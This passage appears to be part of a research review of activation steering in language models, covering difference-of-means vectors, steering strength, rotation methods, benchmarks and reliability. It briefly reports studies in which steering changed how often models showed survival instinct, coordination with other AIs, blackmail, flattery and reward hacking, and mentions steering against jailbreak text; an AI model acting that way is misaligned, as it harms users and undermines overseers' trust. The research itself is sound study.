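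The S-shaped curve for the whole concept appeared in most cases, but less reliably. Curves were messier for early layers and for hard concepts such as lying, and at some strengths the most likely token was a dash or a full stop. In one small Gemma model steered towards evil, the concept seemed to appear, fade and appear again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had counted as evil, and a stricter prompt for the judge removed most of that rise.

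Unusable text can score high on this test. The standard judging prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so "happiness happiness happiness" would pass. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore recommend finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the extra loss within a fixed limit.

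### Does the length of an activation carry the concept?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the idea that steering should only rotate activations without changing their length, which might follow if layers respond only to direction. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, one truthfulness dataset, one toxicity dataset and two sentiment datasets.

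They first trained linear probes to detect each concept from the whole activation, from the activation rescaled to length one, and from its length alone. For sentiment in short film reviews, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% accurate, respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and probes using length alone were between 45% and 58% accurate, close to chance. This was also true for Gemma, although its activations vary much more in length than those of the other models.

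This evidence is mainly about the length of an activation, not the length of the added vector v. Suppose two concepts have raw vectors of length 4 and 12, both at right angles to an activation of length 100. Adding the first turns the activation by 2.3°, and adding the second turns it by 6.8°. If concepts are directions, the length of v determines how far the activation turns towards the concept, so discarding that length loses angular information.

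Aparin and Gaintseva then separated turning from stretching. They took the direction of the difference of means and rotated each activation until its cosine with that direction, which they call the concept score γ, reached a chosen value. They multiplied the activation's length by a factor β, where β = 1 preserves it exactly. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average improvement on the four steering tasks:

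| Concept score γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a concept score of 0.7, making activations 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons and had little effect on task performance. Strictly preserving length is therefore the wrong rule at high strength, but a model whose perplexity is 83.5 times normal is also broken. Steering achieves most of its gain by γ = 0.3, where length makes almost no difference.

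Adding v lengthens activations as a side effect. An activation at right angles to v grows by 40% when enough of v is added to reach a concept score of 0.7. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose α separately for each token so that addition and rotation reached the same score, the two methods had similar average effects on the tasks. But at high scores, addition usually had much lower perplexity and kept more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

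They suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. That can't be the whole explanation, because at a fixed angle the concept makes up the same share of the next layer's input, whatever the activation's length. The effect of length must arise when later layers add their outputs. If strongly rotating the activation makes those outputs abnormal, they distort a longer activation less.

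Restoring the original length is sometimes harmless. In another comparison, Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, choosing α to reach a given average concept score. Shrinking each result back to its original length changed almost nothing. Turning every activation by the same angle also preserved length but gave much higher perplexity at high strength.

Of the two length-preserving methods, equal-angle rotation turns every token's activation by the same angle, while adding a constant vector turns shorter activations more. A constant vector of length 20 turns an activation of length 50 by 22° and one of length 1,000 by about 1°. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt often has an enormous activation that other tokens attend to heavily. Rotation turns this activation much further than constant addition does, which may be why rotation does more damage.

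### What this means for the raw vector

Adding v at its original length usually turns the activation modestly and barely changes its length. Wu and colleagues measured raw vectors in five Qwen3 models and found them 12% to 27% as long as the activations. If a vector were at right angles to the activation, adding it at α = 1 would turn the activation by 7° to 15° and lengthen it by at most 4%. The concept score would rise from zero to between 0.12 and 0.26. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexities of about 1.1 to 1.7 times normal in that range. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that adding the vector at its raw length and rotating by the same angle are nearly the same edit. The choice between them matters mainly at several times the raw length.

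The angular view weakens one claim for α = 1. Adding v moves the control mean onto the anchor mean, but it turns a token's activation about twice as far if that activation is half as long as a typical control. The angle also depends on the layer, since activations tend to grow with depth, as Vu and Nguyen show for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A raw vector from one layer therefore turns activations too little in a much later layer. The vector should come from the layer where the experimenter adds it, and preferably from tokens with activations about as long as those it will steer.

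### Rotation at a fixed length

Rotation methods let the experimenter choose an angle in place of α. The simplest, which Aparin and Gaintseva call spherical steering, works in the plane that contains the activation and v. If s is the unit vector along v, and w is the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to s, the edit is

h′ = ‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) w)

With γ = 0.5, every activation keeps its original length and ends up 60° from v. In one test, Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated w by 0.2 radians (about 11°) while holding the concept score and the length fixed, and perplexity rose by about a further 22%. This is a reason to keep the direction of w, as both addition and spherical steering do.

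Spherical steering had the highest task scores of the methods compared, already at γ = 0.5, but it raised perplexity substantially when scores were high. Addition with a separate α for each token gave a better balance between task score and perplexity.

Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, uses one fixed plane for all activations. They compute a difference of means at many points in the model and use the one most similar to the others as the first axis. The second axis comes from the first principal component of all these differences. To steer, they rotate the part of the activation that lies in the plane to a chosen angle and leave the rest unchanged. If that part is (3, 4), rotating it onto the first axis gives (5, 0).

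Rotation preserves the activation's length in the plane, which is 5 in this example, so the concept's reading can't exceed 5. Addition can increase the reading without limit. However, rotation can turn the activation to any angle in the plane, while addition can turn it only as far as v or its opposite.

Vu and Nguyen steered models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in ten-degree steps around the circle. Models of 7 billion or more wrote coherent text throughout, but both 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent. An adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along the first axis, kept perplexity closer to normal. It also preserved accuracy on six short benchmarks at most angles, though accuracy clearly dropped in one of the small models.

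This is weaker evidence for rotation than it appears. The first axis was computed by subtracting activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones, so activations on ordinary benchmark questions may mostly have negative readings along it, and the adaptive version leaves those unchanged. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions, too few to detect a small loss.

### Moving each activation to a target

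To avoid pushing tokens that already express the concept, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, first measure how far each activation extends along the steering direction. Suppose the control mean is at 0 on this axis, the anchor mean is at 4, and the boundary between the two classes is at 2. The three methods they compare treat tokens differently:

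| Token's position | Constant shift by 4 | Move to the target, 4 | Reflect across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 (unchanged) | 3 (unchanged) |

Target projection moves every token below the boundary to the same position on the axis, which can be set beyond the anchor mean. The mirror method moves a token farther the more it falls below the boundary. Both methods use the distance between the classes, which is the raw vector's length, and the position of each class on the axis, so a unit vector alone would not be enough for either.

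Herbster and colleagues tried to restore honesty and compassion in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model told to be dishonest or dismissive. They found their direction with logistic regression, but it was close to the difference of means. They scaled the constant shift so that α = 1 covered the gap between the class means. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that best restored the trait without much loss of coherence.

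All three methods restored the traits to a similar degree. On Llama, honesty reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion 71 to 78. The side effects differed more. The constant shift lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while the mirror method preserved those scores best. Target projection did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, the activations for neutral text lay near or below the boundary, so the method kept changing tokens that had nothing to do with honesty.

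The constant shift also caused the most repetition in conversations of five or ten turns, and the mirror method caused the least. In the longer conversations, which tested compassion, the text became less coherent over time under the constant shift but not under the other two methods.

Most of the advantage could come from leaving some tokens unchanged rather than from the target. Herbster and colleagues didn't test a constant shift applied only to tokens below the boundary, which is close to what Singh and colleagues did for toxicity. Testing this would show whether the problem is v or adding v to every token.

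The amount added can also vary smoothly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, examined an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to the weights of a small Qwen model, which improved its mathematics by reducing repetitive loops. They showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction d, with a strength that is linear in the current activation:

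h′ = h + (g·h)d

The vector g determines how strongly each activation is pushed, and training it improved the results further. Target projection has a similar form below the boundary, because the distance to the target is also a linear function of the activation plus a constant.

### Activation basins

A small increase in α sometimes changes the output abruptly, whereas normalisation alone would make the effect of α level off gradually. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation step by step around a circle, keeping its length fixed, and measured how fast the output of a few later layers changed. The output changed slowly in the regions around activations from real text, called basins, and quickly between them. The slow change means that the layers were shrinking small disturbances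 within a basin.

On this account, a steering vector that is too short leaves the activation in its original basin, where the later layers undo much of the push. A slightly longer one moves the activation into the next basin, and a much longer one may push it past that basin. The best α would depend on where each activation starts.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference of means at layer 16. They compared four ways of setting the strength, on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The first, mean-shift steering, sets α to 1. The second uses the fixed α that worked best on separate Wikipedia examples. The third, the adaptive method, moves each activation to the slowest point of the next basin, but adds nothing if the activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin. The fourth uses knowledge of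 the result to pick the best strength for each token, which gives an upper limit. Each cell shows how often the likeliest next token was Chinese, and then how often it was clearly not Chinese. The rest were punctuation and other ambiguous tokens.

| Strength | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector, α = 1 | 59.2% / 17.2% | 58.6% / 18.7% |
| Best fixed α | 68.1% / 11.2% | 74.8% / 8.2% |
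| Adaptive | 69.1% / 10.6% | 77.9% / 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% / 4.4% | 82.4% / 3.9% |

This is a rare direct test of the raw length. Without tuning, v switched the language for more than half of the tokens, so the distance between the means was a reasonable first guess for the strength. Tuning α improved on this, and adapting α to each token added a much smaller but consistent improvement. The adaptive method also requires extra runs of several layers to find each basin.

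The experiment measures only the next token's script, not whether the Chinese makes sense. It also doesn't show that basins are why the adaptive method works, since another rule that varied α by token might work just as well.

### One vector, four tasks

The theorems and the basins both allow the effect of v to change in kind, not just in degree, as v gets longer. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports an extreme case. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, with only one task at each strength. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment.

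Lengthening the vector along Hewitt's direction changes the concept it represents. This is a counterexample to "Intensity as Scaling", the part of the linear representation hypothesis that says a longer vector along a concept's direction means more of the same concept. A second experiment challenges the other part, "Composition as Addition". Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

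Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, with a training objective that rewarded this behaviour, so none of them is a difference of means. The experiments show that such directions exist and that later layers can respond very nonlinearly to a vector's length. They don't show how often an ordinary mean-difference vector behaves this way. The eleven models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested mostly showed more of the intended concept as α increased. The Gemma model that produced "cold" and "sad" before it produced evil is a mild example of the effect with a mean-difference vector.

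Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that trained vectors are unnatural. Hewitt considers averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions odd too, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

A mean-difference vector at α = 1 has the anchor mean as a reference point, which Hewitt's four strengths lack. At α = 4, however, the steered activation may lie far from anything in the data, and a vector that adds joy at one length could add something else at four times that length. Experimenters therefore have to read the output at every strength they plan to use.

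## How reliably mean-difference vectors steer language models

Most of the evidence for steering with difference-of-means vectors comes from contrasts between whole prompts or whole texts. Researchers read activations at one token per prompt, or average them over an entire response, and take the comparison from a different text. The closest token-level evidence comes from reasoning models, where steering with vectors computed from labelled stretches of text made behaviours such as backtracking more or less frequent. Researchers have tested subtracting averages thoroughly and keeping the vector's original length to some extent, but they have hardly tested comparison tokens taken from the same sentence.

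### The first results, in 2023

The method looked dependable at first. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat on seven behaviours with Contrastive Activation Addition, whose paired prompts differ only in the final answer letter. They scored each vector on 50 new multiple-choice questions, by the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. They also tried a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked for the same behaviour. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with a multiplier of 1:

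| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

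The vector alone beat the system prompt on four behaviours, and adding it to the prompt helped on five. Sycophancy hardly moved, and with only 50 questions a change of 0.03 could be chance. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions took ten minutes on two. Steering the fine-tuned model moved three of the seven behaviours further in both directions.

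These scores all come from questions with lettered answers. Later tests on other models showed that a vector can raise such scores by making one letter more likely. Panickssery and colleagues also steered free text, but they studied only seven behaviours and one family of models.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison. It tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each. Each concept had 144 example responses, half with the concept and half without it. The difference-of-means vector was the average activation over all tokens in the responses with the concept minus the average over all tokens in those without it, so the contrast was between whole texts.

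To score steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues gave the model ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each method and concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

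| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, statistically tied with the linear probe and ReFT-r1. It also steered better than the other simple vectors. But prompting beat every steering method, by a wide margin in the larger model. The score for prompting rose from about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter model, while the best difference-of-means score rose only from 0.297 to 0.322.

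An average of 0.239 means that only between 12% and 24% of the responses scored above zero, because every response that does so scores between 1 and 2. The other responses left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were not fluent. For prompting, the same calculation gives between 45% and 89%.

The contrasting examples in AxBench were poorly matched, which probably hurt the difference of means. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those without it, answering different instructions drawn from a wider mix of text, code and mathematics. The vector therefore included differences in writer and topic as well as the concept. ReFT-r1 learned from the same examples, but it was also trained to make the desired responses more likely, which could reduce the influence of differences that didn't help. ReFT-r1 also steered by adding a fixed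 vector, so its score is evidence that much better single vectors existed for these concepts.

### Newer scores on the same scale

Castillo, Liu and colleagues compared steering methods with a model they had pretrained to accept steering signals, using 100 of the AxBench concepts (*Steerable by Design*, November 2026). On a chat version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, the difference of means expressed the concepts almost as strongly as their model did, but only at strengths where text quality had collapsed. On two stronger models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, plain prompting again worked well, expressing the concepts about as well as their model did.

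A month earlier, Scherbakov and colleagues had reported far better results for vectors built from stories. They steered in both directions between 1,035 pairs of opposite concepts and rated the responses with judging prompts adapted from AxBench. The average score at each model's best layer and strength was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B is also one of the two models used in AxBench, where the difference of means scored 0.322 at best.

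Part of the improvement probably comes from how the contrasts were built. A language model first wrote an opening, then continued it into one story for the concept and one for its opposite, so each pair shared its setting, genre and language. Each side had 1,000 stories, and generating the stories for a pair of concepts cost about $0.48. The average still covered all tokens after the first 50, so the method again contrasted whole texts.

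The test was also easier than AxBench, because Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts on the theme of each pair. For hardiness and helplessness, for instance, they asked for a post about whether people can change their economic circumstances. A response can express hardiness there without straying from the question, whereas in AxBench a model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering a question about something else. The score, averaged over both directions, also partly reflects text the model would have written without steering, because an unsteered post about perseverance already expresses hardiness. Running both sets of vectors on the same prompts would show how much the better contrasts contribute.

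In one example, when Qwen3-8B was asked to compare itself with other systems, adding the overclaiming vector made it call itself "the ultimate genius". Steering also helped defend models against an automated attack that found text to make them comply with harmful requests. Steering against the shift this text caused in safety-related directions reduced harmful answers without causing more refusals of harmless requests.

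### Effects that go the wrong way

Average scores can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality and attitudes. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, computed each vector from 250 pairs, and mostly added it at its raw length. For each of 500 new questions, they measured how steering changed the quantity

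m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities.

Steering raised m on average, as intended, but lowered it on about a third of the questions, making the desired answer less likely relative to the other one. That share ranged from 3% in the most reliable dataset to 50% in the least reliable. Tan and colleagues had found a similar overall share in 2024.

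A vector that represented an answer letter would produce this pattern. If it favoured "A", it would raise m when A showed the behaviour and lower m when B did. This can't be the full explanation for datasets where nearly every question moved the right way. The count also includes every fall in m equally, whatever its size, so it measures how often steering backfires but not how badly.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Each kind raised m on average, but none was clearly the best, and none made steering reliable. Two vectors for the same behaviour could have a cosine as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so nearly perpendicular vectors can steer the same behaviour about equally well. Reliability therefore depends more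 on the behaviour and its questions than on the prompt format.

### Signs that a vector will work

Two measurements on the training examples, agreement and separation, helped predict which datasets would steer well. Agreement is the average cosine between v and the difference within each pair. Separation is the distance between the two means along v, divided by the typical spread of each set. When both were high, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions.

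Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets. They too computed vectors with Contrastive Activation Addition, at the last token of each prompt. Their measure of success was steerability, the slope of the average m as the multiplier increases. They compared it with several properties of the examples, including a signal-to-noise ratio

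S = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

which divides the squared length of v by the total variance within the two sets. The table gives the correlations with steerability, first as a range over the six models and then for all models together after removing differences between datasets or between layers.

| Property of the examples | Range over models | Datasets removed | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio S | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
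| Agreement of pairs with v | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily the two sets separate in few dimensions) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the pair differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

S had an overall correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. An experimenter can compute S in seconds, before steering anything.

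Some of this correlation may come from the length of v alone. Contrastive Activation Addition keeps the raw length, so a longer v moves activations further for the same multiplier and tends to give a steeper slope. S also rises with the length of v, so S and the slope would correlate even if every direction were equally good. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found that agreement and separation also predicted how often steering backfires. Length alone is a less convincing explanation for that result, since making a vector longer does not obviously change the sign of its effect.

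Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that S measures how well v recovers the true direction. They tested this on artificial activations in which they knew the true direction, and S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and that direction. The formula for sampling noise explains why. With n examples on each side, the expected cosine is roughly

1 / √(1 + 1/(nS))

so a low S means a noisy vector, unless n is large.

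But noise of this kind is probably not why real vectors fail. Braun found that for most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs of the same kind of multiple-choice data had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The vectors for datasets that steered badly needed more pairs to stabilize, but adding even more would hardly have changed them. The two sets of artificial activations also had no differences in topic or wording, so the test could not show whether S detects a confound. A strong confound would make v longer and could raise S.

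### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, examined individual steering attempts, generating 1.4 million steered responses from three small models across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. They computed each concept's difference-of-means vector from 50 responses with the concept and 50 without, again contrasting texts. GPT-5-nano labelled each steered response as too weak (the concept was missing), successful, or too strong (the response no longer made sense as an answer). Its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

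The table shows the percentage of successful responses, averaged over all the strengths tried. Fan and colleagues left out cases where the unsteered model already expressed the concept.

| Model | All concepts | Surface form (emojis, capital letters) | Discourse (asking a question, giving a warning) | Persona and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 12% | 30% | 27% |
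| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% |

These figures understate what a carefully tuned vector can do, because they include strengths that are clearly too low or too high. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Tuning is hard because the best range differed between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the responses from too weak to too strong.

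Emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, even though they seem simpler than a persona. One possible reason is that the vector acts at every token. This suits a persona, which can affect every word, but emojis should appear only occasionally, and a constant push towards them can produce an unbroken row. Emojis also make up few of the tokens in a response, so averaging over the whole text dilutes their contribution to the vector. Computing the vector only from the tokens where such a concept appears could make it cleaner, but would not show when to add it.

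Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong over the full response. They let the steered model write those tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, so any difference between the two sets of activations must come from steering. The classifier used these differences at several layers and positions. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three outcomes equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions, was about 0.80 for concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 for new ones. It can therefore reject many bad strengths without generating the full responses.

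S describes a whole dataset before any steering, while the classifier applies to a particular prompt and steering strength. Neither shows why a vector fails, but using both could keep an experimenter from relying on an average that does not apply to their case.

### Steering summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; later published in the Findings of EACL 2026) tested how steering affects longer text, which multiple-choice questions do not show. The researchers steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each vector was the mean difference between the last-token activations of 100 pairs of texts, chosen to differ mainly in the one property. They multiplied each vector, at its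 raw length, by values from −5 to 5.

Topic, sentiment and readability responded in every model and dataset. Toxicity usually did not appear until the multiplier exceeded 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. These are the average sentiment scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, where −1 is fully negative and 1 is fully positive:

| Condition | Sentiment |
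|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for an optimistic summary | 0.27 |
| Raw vector, α = 1 | 0.20 |
| Raw vector, α = 2 | 0.79 |

Steering with the vector at its raw length had about the same effect as the prompt here, and at twice that length, the effect was much larger. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong.

Steering reduced the quality of summaries at larger multipliers, while prompting had almost no effect on it. The researchers measured how closely each steered summary matched one written by a person and how often it repeated itself. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the match with human summaries stayed steady for multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and then declined. For toxicity, the match dropped sharply above 1. Across all the models, quality was substantially worse at multipliers above 2 or below −2.

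As steering strength increased, the summaries at first remained fluent but included invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news that was not in the article. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, which can change without changing the facts. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are more dangerous than the repetition for anyone using the summaries, because a measure of fluency would not detect them. In larger models, both problems appeared only at higher strengths.

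Combining a modest vector with a matching prompt worked best. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a multiplier of 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as a multiplier of 1.5 without one, and the smaller vector keeps the model in the range where quality holds up. Comparing steering only against prompting may therefore miss the best option, as Panickssery and colleagues' results for the combination also suggest.

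### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic steered a much larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with vectors for 171 emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. This method contrasted whole stories, with the other emotions as the baseline.

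The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In a message about taking a painkiller for back pain, the readings for several emotions changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the message stayed the same.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between the activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs from a set of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's score tended to be higher when its description gave a higher reading for "blissful" (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when it gave a higher reading for "hostile" (−0.74). They then added a vector at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged.

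Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen over an alternative half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's original relationship with preference and its steering effect was 0.85. This correlation is stronger evidence than a single successful vector, because damage from steering would not put 35 effects in the predicted order.

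Sofroniew and colleagues scaled the vectors to half of the average activation norm instead of keeping their raw length, and added them at several middle layers. Relative to the activations, the scaled vectors were nearly twice as long as the longest raw vector in the five Qwen3 models. The test used forced choices, so it doesn't show how such a large edit would affect a long answer. It also doesn't show whether the "hostile" vector changed the model's preferences or made the activity itself sound hostile. In other experiments, though, the emotion vectors changed how often the model engaged in blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

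### A steering vector written into the weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without training it by gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on an instruction-following test tripled.

Takehi and colleagues presented Astra's edit to Qwen as evidence that Astra can read and write raw weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Astra had improved Qwen by writing Python programs, unlike in the experiments where it did read raw weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues then showed that the edit amounts to steering along a direction built from synthetic pairs. This makes the result less mysterious and supports the use of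 contrastive directions.

Much of the rise from 7.9% could come from ending reasoning loops rather than from better mathematics. Qwen's developers had already warned that the model could fall into such loops, and a model that stays in one cannot give an answer. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that an audit found that changing the model's settings also recovered much of the performance. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) judges the evidence from the original post's eight experiments to be uneven, but credits the researchers with releasing the complete logs.

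Because the edit's push varies with the activation, a constant vector along the same direction might not have worked as well.

The Alignment Forum post *steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then steering with the difference between the two weight changes. This often generalised further than activation steering, but it requires two rounds of training for each behaviour.

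### Why the vectors fail

Fan and colleagues' results leave little doubt that many individual failures come from using the wrong steering strength, since the range that works can be narrow and varies with the concept and the prompt. A wrong strength explains less of the poor average result in AxBench, which chose the strength separately for each concept.

The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the result either. AxBench tested only two layers per model, and the difference of means did better at the earlier layer in both models. But in Gemma 2 9B, that layer was 20 of 42, which is in the middle third, where Scherbakov and colleagues found a broad range of effective layers.

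Poor contrasts may better explain the low difference-of-means score on AxBench. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the difference of means scored 0.297, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. ReFT-r1 used the same examples and added its vector in the same way, so its better direction closed 84% of the gap between the difference of means and prompting. At layer 20 of the larger model, it closed 41%. Some of that improvement may come from training the vector on the steering task itself, which better controls cannot reproduce.

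This explanation could still hold even though none of the seven prompt formats made the unreliable datasets reliable, because the formats varied only the text around the questions. If a dataset's questions do not bring out the behaviour, or its two answers differ in something other than the behaviour, all seven formats have that flaw.

Braun favours a third explanation, that many behaviours are not single directions, so that no constant vector can represent them well. Low agreement among the pairs fits this view, but it can also arise when the behaviour is a perfectly good direction. Suppose every pair contains the same behaviour vector, of length 1, plus or minus a difference of length 3 between the two answer letters, at right angles to it:

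(3, 1) or (−3, 1)

With equal numbers of each, v is (0, 1), which is exactly the behaviour direction, yet its cosine with each pair is only 1/√10, or 0.32. Agreement is low here because the behaviour is weak compared with the letters. Adding v at its raw length would therefore have a small effect, which a larger α or a different format would fix without a more complicated method.

Braun also found that Fisher's discriminant separated the two sets completely, even for datasets that steered badly and whose sets overlapped along v. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly in a different direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to compute the discriminant, and each activation has 4,096 values. With more dimensions than points, some direction will almost always separate two sets perfectly, even if their labels are random.

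Methods that steer with several directions give more direct evidence that a concept can occupy more than one. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) steered sentiment, political leaning and depression in three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared added vectors with conceptors, which keep the directions where activations for a concept vary most and shrink the rest. Both methods used 100 pairs of contrasting sentences per concept. At layers where the concept occupied several dimensions, conceptors steered at least as well as added vectors. Across the settings they tried, 13% of outputs with conceptors were degenerate, compared with 58% with added vectors.

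That difference may not come from the extra dimensions. A conceptor only preserves or shrinks parts of the activation, whereas an added vector can push it arbitrarily far, so a badly chosen strength does more damage with an added vector. A fairer test would compare the two at strengths that change the activations by the same amount. Still, some concepts do need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which form a circle, and the kinds of harmful request that form separate clusters.

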